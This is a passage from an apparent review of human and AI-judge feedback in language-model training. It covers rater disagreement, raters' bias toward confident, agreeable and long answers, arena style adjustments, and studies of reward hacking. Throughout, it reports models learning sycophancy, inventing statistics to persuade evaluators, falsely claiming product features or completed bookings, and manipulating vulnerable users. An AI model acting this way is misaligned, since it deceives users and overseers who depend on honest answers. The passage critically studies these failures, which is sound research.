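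The study measured agreement by intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between the answers. Values below 0.40 conventionally count as poor. Agreement ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 on the eight scales and was 0.269 for all of them together. Disagreement was somewhat greater on answers about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts (scores were about 0.60 points from the psychiatrists' average) than on answers about ADHD (0.46 points).

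Reliability figures are much higher for averaged scores than for a single rater's. The average of the three psychiatrists' scores has a reliability of 0.525. The standard formula for the reliability of an average is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the reliability of one rater and k is the number of raters. By this formula, the average of ten psychiatrists who disagreed to the same extent would reach 0.79, which counts as excellent. But a highly reliable average may still be a compromise between incompatible standards.

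Agreement was lowest on the "boundaries" scale, which covered how clearly an answer conveyed the limits of what an AI model can do. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, while Rater A's scores were spread over 3, 4 and 5. C said in the interview that an answer got a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. For A, it was enough that the answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. C also gave the highest average scores on the two harm scales, where 5 means no harm, so general harshness does not explain C's low scores for boundaries. Each psychiatrist seems to have applied one meaning of "boundaries" consistently, but the study could not test this because they scored each answer only once.

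Jafari and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different clinical philosophies, which more training would not reconcile. The interviews support this, but the wording of the scale may also contribute. Its description of a 2 combines a missing disclaimer with overstepping into diagnosis or treatment, while a 4 requires a clear statement of the model's role. An answer that has no disclaimer, does not overstep and refers the user to a doctor fits neither description. Splitting the scale into two questions might remove some of the disagreement. The researchers present the study only as proof that such disagreement can occur, since three psychiatrists trained in the United States cannot represent the whole profession.

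### Unstable answers or different values

Many researchers treat disagreement between raters as information about their values. In PluriHarms, people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, while more educated, male or liberal raters gave lower ones. Li and colleagues also found that models predicted ratings better when they accounted for who was rating. Raters' traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the researchers allowed traits to interact, while features of the prompts explained 27%. Li and colleagues argue that most of the variation lay between prompts, so traits could not have explained much of it.

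Other work finds more structure in the disagreement. A case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) traces the disagreement largely to stable tendencies of individual raters. It also finds that certain pairs of raters consistently agreed or disagreed, which random answers would not produce. *Who and What?* (2026) attributes much of the variation to how individual raters react to particular items, more than to raters' backgrounds or the items alone.

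In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) argue that the meaning of disagreement between raters depends on the task. If raters are counting how often a name appears in a document, disagreement means that someone has made a mistake. But raters have to draw on their own beliefs to identify sexist language, so their disagreement is worth keeping. Kraus and Kroll also warn against using detailed rules to force agreement. They describe how researchers at UCLA got raters to agree well on levels of violence in television programmes, but the results put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime series.

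If disagreement is informative, a majority label discards some of that information. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains model judges to predict what share of people would choose each answer, though it uses an AI model playing different personas instead of real raters. The share alone does not explain the disagreement, because an even split could mean that half the raters firmly prefer one answer and half the other, or that nobody cares and everyone chooses at random. *Position: Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure* (2026) makes the related argument that pooled comparisons, however many there are, cannot show what conflicting groups of raters each prefer.

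The most direct way to tell whether raters disagree because of noise or different values is to ask the same people again. If their answers are mostly noise, they will disagree with themselves about as often as with each other, whereas if they have different values, they will repeat their own answers and still differ from other people. *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) reports such a comparison for judgements of ambiguous pictures. After five months, raters' new scores correlated at 0.79 with their old ones, compared with about 0.67 between different raters. Both explanations were partly right, since people agreed with themselves more than with others, but much of the disagreement between two people would also have appeared between one person's two attempts.

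A retest need not cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Repeats within one shift could miss changes in a rater's state, such as strain from distressing material. Raters might also give different answers after deliberation.

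It also helps to ask raters for their reasons. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), raters labelled the logical relation between pairs of sentences, explained their labels, and then reviewed their own and each other's explanations. Some labels that had looked like legitimate disagreement turned out to be errors. Even after these reviews, an average of 1.28 different labels per item remained, so some items still had more than one accepted label. Reasons matter most where raters understand a question differently. The psychiatrists might well have repeated their boundary scores in a retest, and only the interviews showed that A and C were applying different rules.

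## Raters' liking for confident, agreeable and long answers

Studies have found that raters tend to favour answers that sound confident, agree with the user or run long. A bias that most raters share doesn't show up as disagreement in their ratings, so researchers have to look for it in other ways, such as deliberately changing one trait of an answer or having someone else check the raters' verdicts.

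### Confidence

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. A hidden instruction told the model to sound cautious and unsure, to sound authoritative and persuasive, to use simple language, or to use complex language. A baseline had no such instruction. One group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of the 1,500 answers, and another marked errors. The researchers then carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

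| Style of answer | Factual errors according to raters | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The raters ranked the three styles for accuracy in the opposite order to the researchers. A developer who relied on the raters would have chosen the assertive style as the most accurate, although the researchers ranked it last.

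The researchers' figures rest on only about 50 to 60 answers per style, so they are weak evidence that assertive answers contained more errors. They are better evidence that raters missed more errors in assertive answers, because the gap between the two columns is 22 points for those answers and 5 for cautious ones. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they accept that their labels are not strictly unbiased. Complex language did not have the same effect. Raters found errors at similar rates in simple and complex answers, and by the researchers' count the complex ones contained somewhat fewer.

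Raters were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers and typically more than £13 an hour, which suggests they spent less than three minutes checking each pair for seven kinds of error. At that speed, it is tempting to judge answers by their tone.

Hosking and colleagues show that raters' general impression of an answer can influence how they judge narrow questions, such as the one InstructGPT's developers had asked about made-up facts, even though these seem safer than asking which answer is better. In an earlier experiment, they sometimes showed raters an answer that the model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly called it irrelevant, but also rated it less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither quality depends on the prompt.

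Overall scores reflected factual errors even less well. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, while a factual error lowered it much less. Scores reflected errors more closely when raters had just checked for them, so asking raters to check first may help, but only with errors they can find.

The study offers less evidence that the bias passes into models. Assertiveness and overall quality scores correlated at 0.68, and Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models with similar quality scores. But the models differed in many other ways, so RLHF may not be the cause. Wen and colleagues later compared the same models before and after RLHF. All the models in the Hosking study date from 2023, so the gap may differ in current ones.

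### Agreement

Early chatbots gave in to users easily. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned a correct answer, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly said it had made a mistake 98% of the time. When a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27%.

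"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" examined whether human feedback contributes to sycophancy, using 15,000 comparisons from data that Anthropic used to train its assistants. GPT-4 described each pair of answers on 23 features, and a regression estimated how much each feature affected the rater's choice. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. However, no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

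The researchers then wrote prompts around 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. For each one, they compared a convincing answer that agreed with the user to one that corrected the user. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure overstates the model's preference for agreement, because the paper's example of a bare correction is a single sentence saying that the claim doesn't seem right. The agreeing answer usually scored lower than a correction that explained the mistake, but it still scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions, those Claude 2 was most likely to accept as true.

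Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging a reply to someone else's mistake, so flattery of the rater can't explain their errors. They probably didn't know the answer, which they couldn't look up without internet access, and found the false explanation convincing.

Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues told a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions and kept the answer with the highest reward. About 75% of the selected answers were still sycophantic, compared with 25% when an ideal judge that always favoured the truth chose them. Two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but all three were present before it began, so reinforcement learning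 was not the only source.

The public reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested in 2026 still favoured answers that agreed with a false belief on 30–40% of prompts.

### Length, formatting and tone

Public arenas have the most data on style, because they collect votes on a large scale. They can estimate the effect of style by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry model, as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) did for Chatbot Arena, which the LMSYS research group then ran:

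P(A preferred to B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ·z)

Here β is a model's strength, z is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is the weight voters give to style. For length, z is based on (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B). A difference of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) gives 0.02 when the answers are 520 and 500 tokens long, but 0.33 when they are 40 and 20. The regression estimates all the β and γ values together, and the adjusted ranking uses only β.

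Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249. The three measures of Markdown formatting (headings, bold type and lists) had coefficients between 0.019 and 0.031. These rose to between 0.044 and 0.111 when LMSYS left length out, presumably because longer answers tend to have more formatting.

The first place did not change, but many others did:

| Model | Rank before adjustment | Rank after adjustment |
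|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

After LMSYS adjusted its rankings for style, two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell below most of the leading ones. Users had already been asking why GPT-4o mini ranked so high, and the drop fits the suspicion that style had raised both models' rankings. The adjustment can't prove this, because the regression may count some of an answer's quality as style. LMSYS points out that an answer to a reasoning question may be both longer and better because it shows its working.

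Raters show similar tastes in more recent data. In MultiPref, the public dataset that Ferrara and colleagues used, when one answer was at least 1.5 times as long as the other, raters chose the longer one about 73% of the time (log-odds of 0.99). They chose formatted answers over unformatted ones about as often.

In 2025, Arena added emojis and tone to its adjustment, using a Gemini model to classify the tone of each conversation. Arena found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones slightly more than half the time, perhaps because some users ask a chatbot to insult them. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, which Arena published under its former name, LMArena, reports that length still mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.238, compared with 0.029 for a very positive tone. The coefficient for emojis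 was slightly below zero, so they did not seem to win votes by themselves.

According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site used unadjusted scores for its new search leaderboard in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that corrects for length and Markdown, and also for loading time, which has nothing to do with an answer's content.

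### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. Four days later, it began withdrawing the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In OpenAI's early assessment, several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

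Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared it with the old one. Such comparisons use measures including thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The clicks were therefore both a new training signal and part of the test. A model that had learned to win approval by agreeing with people would probably do well on that test, and the users did seem to like the update.

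OpenAI's offline tests, which run on fixed sets of prompts, looked good too, but none of those required for a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI chose to trust the favourable numbers over these vague doubts, and later called that the wrong decision. It has since said it will add sycophancy tests and block launches over behavioural problems even when user comparisons look good.

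User feedback was among the signals that convinced OpenAI of the fault within two days of the full release, which suggests that at least some users could see it. The earlier test had recorded whether users liked the model but had no measure that could show why. This one case does not show that expert doubts deserve priority in general, since testers may voice similar doubts about updates that turn out to be fine.

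### Llama 4 in the arena

In the same month Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Meta announced that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena, which put it in second place. The downloadable version was different, and it ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, as The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports.

LMArena published more than 2,000 contests involving the experimental version of Meta's Llama 4. In them, the model gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The rules did not expressly forbid customised versions, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, and Meta had labelled the entry "Experimental". Meta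 told reporters that it experimented with many versions.

A model tuned to please human judges had thus done very well with them. Adjusting for style removed only part of its advantage, moving the experimental version from second place to fifth. Some of the remaining gap to the other version's 32nd place may come from traits that the adjustment did not yet cover, such as tone, which Arena added later. The two versions may also have differed in substance. The Decoder notes that neighbouring models often had very close scores, so a gap of many ranks can exaggerate the difference between models.

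Companies can also fit a leaderboard without tuning a model for it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines undisclosed private testing on Arena, in which a company tests variants before release and reports only some of the scores. This is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models instead of answers. If ten variants are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. New votes can correct this error. Since September 2025, LMArena has marked the score of a model tested anonymously as "preliminary" until the model has received enough votes after release. But if the variants differ in style, the company will also tend to pick the style voters like best, and new votes won't remove that advantage because voters will still prefer that style.

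### A bias that comes from the model's own answers

In all these cases raters liked the trait itself, or at least trusted it. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that training can also strengthen a trait that raters do not like. Developers usually ask raters to compare answers written by the model being trained. If the model's better answers happen to share an irrelevant trait, raters will choose answers with that trait because those answers are better. The label records which answer won but not why, so the reward model may learn to reward the trait as well as the quality.

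The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to behave this way. When a prompt contained the words "can you", about half the model's answers were good and mentioned "AI", and the rest were poor and did not. The researchers used GPT-4.1 in place of human raters to rank four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, then paired the best and worst answers to each prompt. Only the higher-ranked answer mentioned AI in 41% of the pairs, and only the lower-ranked one did in 0.12%. Human raters produced a similar imbalance, with figures of 36% and 1.3%.

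When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the keyword "AI" 79% of the time. Yet the reward model trained on its rankings gave the higher score to the answer with "AI" in 77% of such pairs. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of answers containing the keyword from 19% to 100%. In further experiments with best-of-n sampling, the same process amplified sexist claims, promotion of brands such as Tesla and Coca-Cola, and statements about self-preservation.

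Selecting answers with four independent reward models still made the keyword more common, even though these models preferred answers without it when the content was similar. This happened because the good answers were the ones that contained the keyword. Repeated rounds of fresh comparisons did not begin to slow the growth of the bias toward the keyword until the fourth round. The fifth round largely suppressed the bias, but quality also improved more slowly. Of three reward models designed to resist such shortcuts, two limited the bias but lost much of the gain in quality. With the third, the bias reached 100%.

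Alignment tampering does not require intent, despite its name. It requires a link between the trait and quality, which the researchers built in deliberately. When they removed the link, the trait did not spread, but even a weak link was enough for best-of-16 sampling to raise the trait's frequency from 11% to 33%. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training. They cite earlier work in which reward models trained on truthfulness data showed political bias, which makes this plausible, though an accidental link would probably be weaker than the main one in their experiment.

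Biased comparisons can also affect models other than the one that wrote them. Two models without the built-in link used the keyword more after training on the biased data, with one rising from 10% to 21% and the other from 11% to 15%. This could affect developers who reuse public preference data.

### Modelling the raters' leaning

If a developer already suspects a trait, the arena's adjustment can also work inside training. Ferrara and colleagues do this in bias-adjusted DPO, or BA-DPO. For each comparison, the penalty is

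−log σ(u + θ·d)

where u measures how far training has raised the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. θ is the rater's leaning towards the trait, which the method estimates during training. d is 1 if only the chosen answer has the trait, −1 if only the rejected one has it, and 0 if they are alike.

At the start of training, when u = 0, ordinary DPO gives every comparison a weight of 0.5. If θ = 0.8, a win for the answer with the trait instead gets a weight of σ(−0.8), about 0.31, because the rater's leaning already explains part of it. A win for the answer without the trait gets 0.69. When two answers are equally good, raters with this leaning choose the one with the trait 69% of the time. So 69% of these comparisons push the model towards the trait with weight 0.31, and 31% push it away with weight 0.69, which cancels out.

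On the simulated raters, whose leanings were known, BA-DPO removed 81–95% of the shift that ordinary DPO caused. Its estimates of individual raters' leanings had correlations of at least 0.95 with the true values. But knowing who cast each vote hardly changed the trained model, and a single θ for all raters did nearly as well.

The results with MultiPref's real raters were more modest. Ordinary DPO lengthened the smaller model's answers from 289 tokens to 385, and BA-DPO brought them down to 335–341. A rival method designed specifically to reduce length removed more of the increase but overcorrected, so the model came to favour the shorter answer when two answers differed in length. At its published strength, that method cut answers to 138 tokens and produced more Markdown than ordinary DPO.

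Ferrara and colleagues could not easily tell whether the shorter answers were better, because the reward model they used as a judge seemed to have the same bias towards length that they were trying to remove. With the larger language model, the reward model's scores rose with answer length, from 4.9 for the starting model to 6.7 for the method that produced the longest answers.

BA-DPO corrects only traits that the developer names and can detect in the text. When the researchers named one of two biased traits, the model remained biased on the other. The developer must also decide how common the trait should be, because that can't be determined from the votes of raters who share a bias. By default, BA-DPO keeps the starting model's rate, including any bias that model already had. The developer can instead set a target, such as equal use of men's and women's names, but length has no obvious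 target. Ferrara and colleagues suggest estimating the right level from a few judgements by raters known to be unbiased.

The keyword experiment would be a hard case for BA-DPO. A developer would first have to suspect that the word "AI" was a source of bias. Even then, because answers with the keyword won almost every contest against answers without it, the method would probably mistake much of the difference in quality for a liking for the word.

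## Whether training on approval makes people worse judges

Raters who mistake confidence for accuracy make errors on any model's answers. If training a model on their approval makes it produce more answers that fool them, the same people should make more errors judging its answers after training. To test this, researchers need people's verdicts on the model's answers from before and after training, and an answer key to check those verdicts. Wen and colleagues ran the best-known test and presented it at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference.

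### Two tasks with answer keys

The reading task used QuALITY, a collection of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. Each question had two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The answer key came from groups of three to five people who worked without a time limit. The programming task used problems from APPS. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's unit tests (34 on average), which run it on set inputs and check the outputs.

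Wen and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models in three set-ups. Two were for reading, one using a "task-specific" reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other using a "general" reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. The third was for programming. The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they studied how their evaluators checked programs. The evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in APPS. This reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as the evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

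Thirty-five people hired through Upwork judged the reading answers, and ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. All had completed a trial round, and they earned more for correct verdicts. They had three minutes to judge each reading answer, with access to the passage, and ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own tests. The researchers sampled 250 questions per task and collected verdicts on answers from before and after training. Evaluators didn't know which model had written an answer and never judged the same question twice.

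| Set-up | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as right. Correctness hardly improved in any set-up, and *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on reward design, gives the change for the general reward model as −1.8 points. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong more than 50% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss.

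In the general set-up, it is possible to estimate where the extra approval went. About half of the answers were right both before and after training. If T is the share of right answers that evaluators accept and F the share of wrong ones, then

approval = (T + F) / 2

wrong verdicts = (1 − T + F) / 2

Adding the two equations gives a rise in F of about 9.4 + 7.4 = 16.8 points, and subtracting them gives a rise in T of about 2, so nearly all of the new approval went to wrong answers. The table shows a larger rise in false positives, 23.5 points, because Wen and colleagues calculated that rate only on questions that both models got wrong.

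There were about 100 such questions in each set-up, so the standard error of the change is roughly 7 points, and rises of 18 to 24 points are unlikely to be due to chance. Individually, 71% and 76% of evaluators in the two reading set-ups got worse, as did nine of the ten programmers. They didn't seem to be trying less hard. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

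On the reading task, both models invented evidence, but the trained one did it more convincingly. It backed a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up statistics, and an evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. On the programming task, the trained model's wrong programs were harder to follow and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One of them passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but evaluators caught its error because it was easy to see.

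Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on the answer key, as a control. Correctness rose, and false positives rose much less than under the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flaws in the reward caused the harm, rather than reinforcement learning itself. Approval rose only slightly or even fell, partly because the reading model was not rewarded for arguing well and left evaluators unsure. A developer who looked only at approval would therefore have preferred the models that had learned to mislead over those that had improved.

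However, training on correct answers can make people worse judges. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that rewarding a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems made its solutions harder for people to check when they had little time.

### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged the reading results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR 2026). They had planned to build on the experiment, but when they reran it, each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the starting model chose B in 88.5% of cases.

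They looked for the cause in the code and found that it cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. When they asked GPT-4o whether the remaining text was enough to settle the question, its answer was no in about 88% of cases. The reward model received only the question, the two options, and the trained model's answer and argument, without any of the story. So the trained model usually couldn't work out the right answer, the reward model couldn't recognise one, and there was little left to learn except how to sound convincing.

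Chandna and colleagues then repeated the general set-up with the full story for both models. They had to replace Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's prompt. Accuracy rose along with the reward, from about 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%.

They attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but one of their own tests contradicts this. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance and the reward hacking did not return. So the newer model or the prompts must have made a difference too. They also define reward hacking as rising reward with falling accuracy, which excludes a model whose accuracy stays flat, even if its wrong answers are becoming more persuasive.

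Only human evaluators could show whether that happened, and Chandna and colleagues did not run a human study. They also reran just one of the three set-ups, because they had little computing power. They did not test the task-specific reward model, but argue that it must have the same problem because it was also trained without the stories.

### The reply

Wen and colleagues replied at the end of the version of the post on the online forum LessWrong. They describe their experiment as a "model organism", a system built to study a problem under controlled conditions, and say the flaws in the reward were deliberate. They had not prompted the model to deceive, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded it for deceiving people. They argue that an exploitable reward does not make the resulting deception intentional, but accept that intention is a matter of degree.

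The reward model was not shown the story, to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long text. This is reasonable, since most people take around fifteen minutes to read a passage of 5,000 tokens and the evaluators had three. But a person with three minutes can still look up a quotation, which the reward model could not do. Chandna and colleagues note that the human judges in the earlier work that inspired this design had a tool that verified quotations.

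Wen and colleagues' reply is weaker on why the trained model's input was cut. They say that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. That may be true, but raters' lack of time doesn't justify cutting the story the model has to answer questions about. A developer who noticed that a model couldn't see most of that text would probably fix the problem.

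The two sides also disagree about whether the paper disclosed these choices. Chandna and colleagues say it never mentioned them, but a table in its appendix lists the reward model's inputs, and the story is not among them. The paper does not mention cutting texts. Its main text presents the training as standard practice, and a commenter on the post points out that later papers have cited it as a natural example of misalignment. "Model organism" describes the reading experiment better.

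### What the evaluators' errors still show

People with the full passage in front of them accepted many more wrong answers after the model was trained, and the re-examination does not cast doubt on that result. So a model that had learned to persuade a reward model had also become better at persuading people, which was not inevitable. Kirchner and colleagues found the same kind of transfer when they trained a model to write wrong solutions that would fool a small AI checker. As training went on, people also became worse at judging those solutions.

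The reading results can't show how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. In the rerun with full stories, the model could earn a higher reward by being right, and it learned to do so.

The programming result holds up better, though it also has flaws. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and its 384-token limit on programs may have encouraged dense programs, which are harder to check. Even so, Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults explained most of the effect. If the control had the same limits, it also counts against that explanation, because training on all the official tests raised false positives much less than training on the two easiest. However, the result depends on ten evaluators, and the drop in their accuracy was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). The researchers also wrote the reward rule themselves,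 so the experiment shows what happens when training imitates evaluators' testing habits, not what a reward model learns from their choices.

### When the model knows the answer

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested what happens when the model has the facts but the rater doesn't. Their chatbot advised shoppers on three products. It could see a table of each product's features, while the shopper had to ask. During training, another language model played the shopper and rated the advice as soon as the conversation ended.

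The researchers scored each purchase by its actual value to the shopper. Buying a product without the required feature scored −1 and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1. As training went on, satisfaction rose but this score fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked.

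Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots on 200 real people. One had been trained on immediate ratings, and the other on ratings that the simulated shopper gave after finding out whether the product was suitable.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
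| Actual value to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

One of the two chatbots left shoppers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing, yet a developer who collected only immediate ratings would have found the two about equally good. The study didn't include people who used the chatbot as it was before training, so it can't show how much worse shoppers' judgement became. It does show that real people can give similar ratings to chatbots that differ greatly in quality.

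*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a second study by the same group, compared what such a chatbot said before and after training on immediate ratings. When a product lacked the feature the shopper wanted, the share of answers claiming that it had the feature rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. When the chatbot had no information about the feature, the share rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The test contained equal numbers of products with the feature, without it and with no information about it, so these figures imply that a "yes" from the chatbot was backed by the available information about 73% of the time before training and 39% afterwards. The chatbot's own estimates of what was true, which the researchers measured with multiple-choice questions, changed much less than its claims did, so it seems to have mostly kept track of the truth but stopped reporting it.

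These results suggest that giving the model the facts is not enough if the rater can't check them:

| Experiment | Could the model find the truth? | Could the training signal check it? | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, reading | Rarely | No | More approval, little change in correctness |
| Chandna and colleagues, full stories | Yes | Yes | Accuracy above 70%, no human test |
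| Wen and colleagues, programming | Usually | Partly | More approval, little change in correctness |
| Liang and colleagues, shopping | Yes | No | More satisfaction, worse purchases |

The experiments differ in many other ways, and all of them used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far weaker than the leading models of 2026. Stronger models will more often be able to give the right answer, which should make honesty an easier way to win approval. But they will also be used for more work that raters can't check, which has the opposite effect.

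Fabricated citations may be an example in released models, because a reader who doesn't look up a reference can't tell whether it exists. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) used 900 questions to compare twelve open models from different stages of training. Fabrication rose from 4.8% in models without further training to 56.7% in models with it. A simple scoring program that used only surface features of the citations scored the further-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven". Further training also teaches models to follow instructions, including requests for sources, and the study didn't vary the reward or ask people to judge the answers.

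### Paid raters and users

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback can reward a model for misleading people. They say this has already happened in products through feedback from users, as in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew, but they think paid raters are an importantly different case.

It makes sense to separate paid raters from users, because a company can train raters, pay them for accuracy and drop the careless ones. Wen and colleagues started with 45 readers and kept 35, removing those whose accuracy was too low, especially if they agreed blindly with the model. Users judge answers to their own questions without instructions, and may click thumbs-up because an answer supports what they already wanted to do.

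A model can also learn about a user from the conversation and adapt to that person. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, some of whom asked for support with harmful habits such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage those users while giving the others appropriate advice. Those users were fairly easy to recognise in the experiment, because their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. But an average rating would hardly reveal harm to such a small group, and the manipulative models often did no worse than before this training on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

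Paid raters are still vulnerable to some kinds of deception. In another of these experiments, the chatbot learned to tell users it had booked a ticket when the booking had failed. Users couldn't see the failed attempt, and a paid rater who saw only the conversation would probably have approved of the answer too.

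## AI models as judges in place of people

A model judge costs less than a human rater and doesn't get tired. In principle, it could also catch errors that people miss, but that depends partly on how developers choose judges, and they have mostly chosen ones that agree with people.

### How a model judge works

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of using AI models as judges. The judge receives a prompt with instructions, a user's question and two answers labelled A and B. It writes a short explanation, then a verdict for A, B or a tie. A judge can also score one answer at a time, which is more practical when there are many models to compare.

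The order in which an AI judge sees two answers strongly affects its verdict. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, then showed AI judges each pair of similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, and Claude v1 in only 24%. When the verdicts differed, both judges had usually picked whichever answer came first. The usual precaution is to run every comparison twice with the order swapped, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. This corrects for bias toward the first position, but not for bias toward features of the answer itself, such as its length.

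To test whether AI judges favour longer answers, researchers took 23 answers containing numbered lists and added a reworded copy of each list. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, most of the twelve judges still chose the longer answer more often than human raters did on most criteria.

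AI judges can also be worse at checking an answer than at producing one. On ten mathematics questions, each shown twice with the order of the answers swapped, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. One was an elementary problem that it solved correctly when asked separately, so the wrong answer in the prompt seems to have misled it. When GPT-4 first solved each problem alone and then saw its own solution as a reference, failures fell to 3 of 20.

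### What agreement with people can establish

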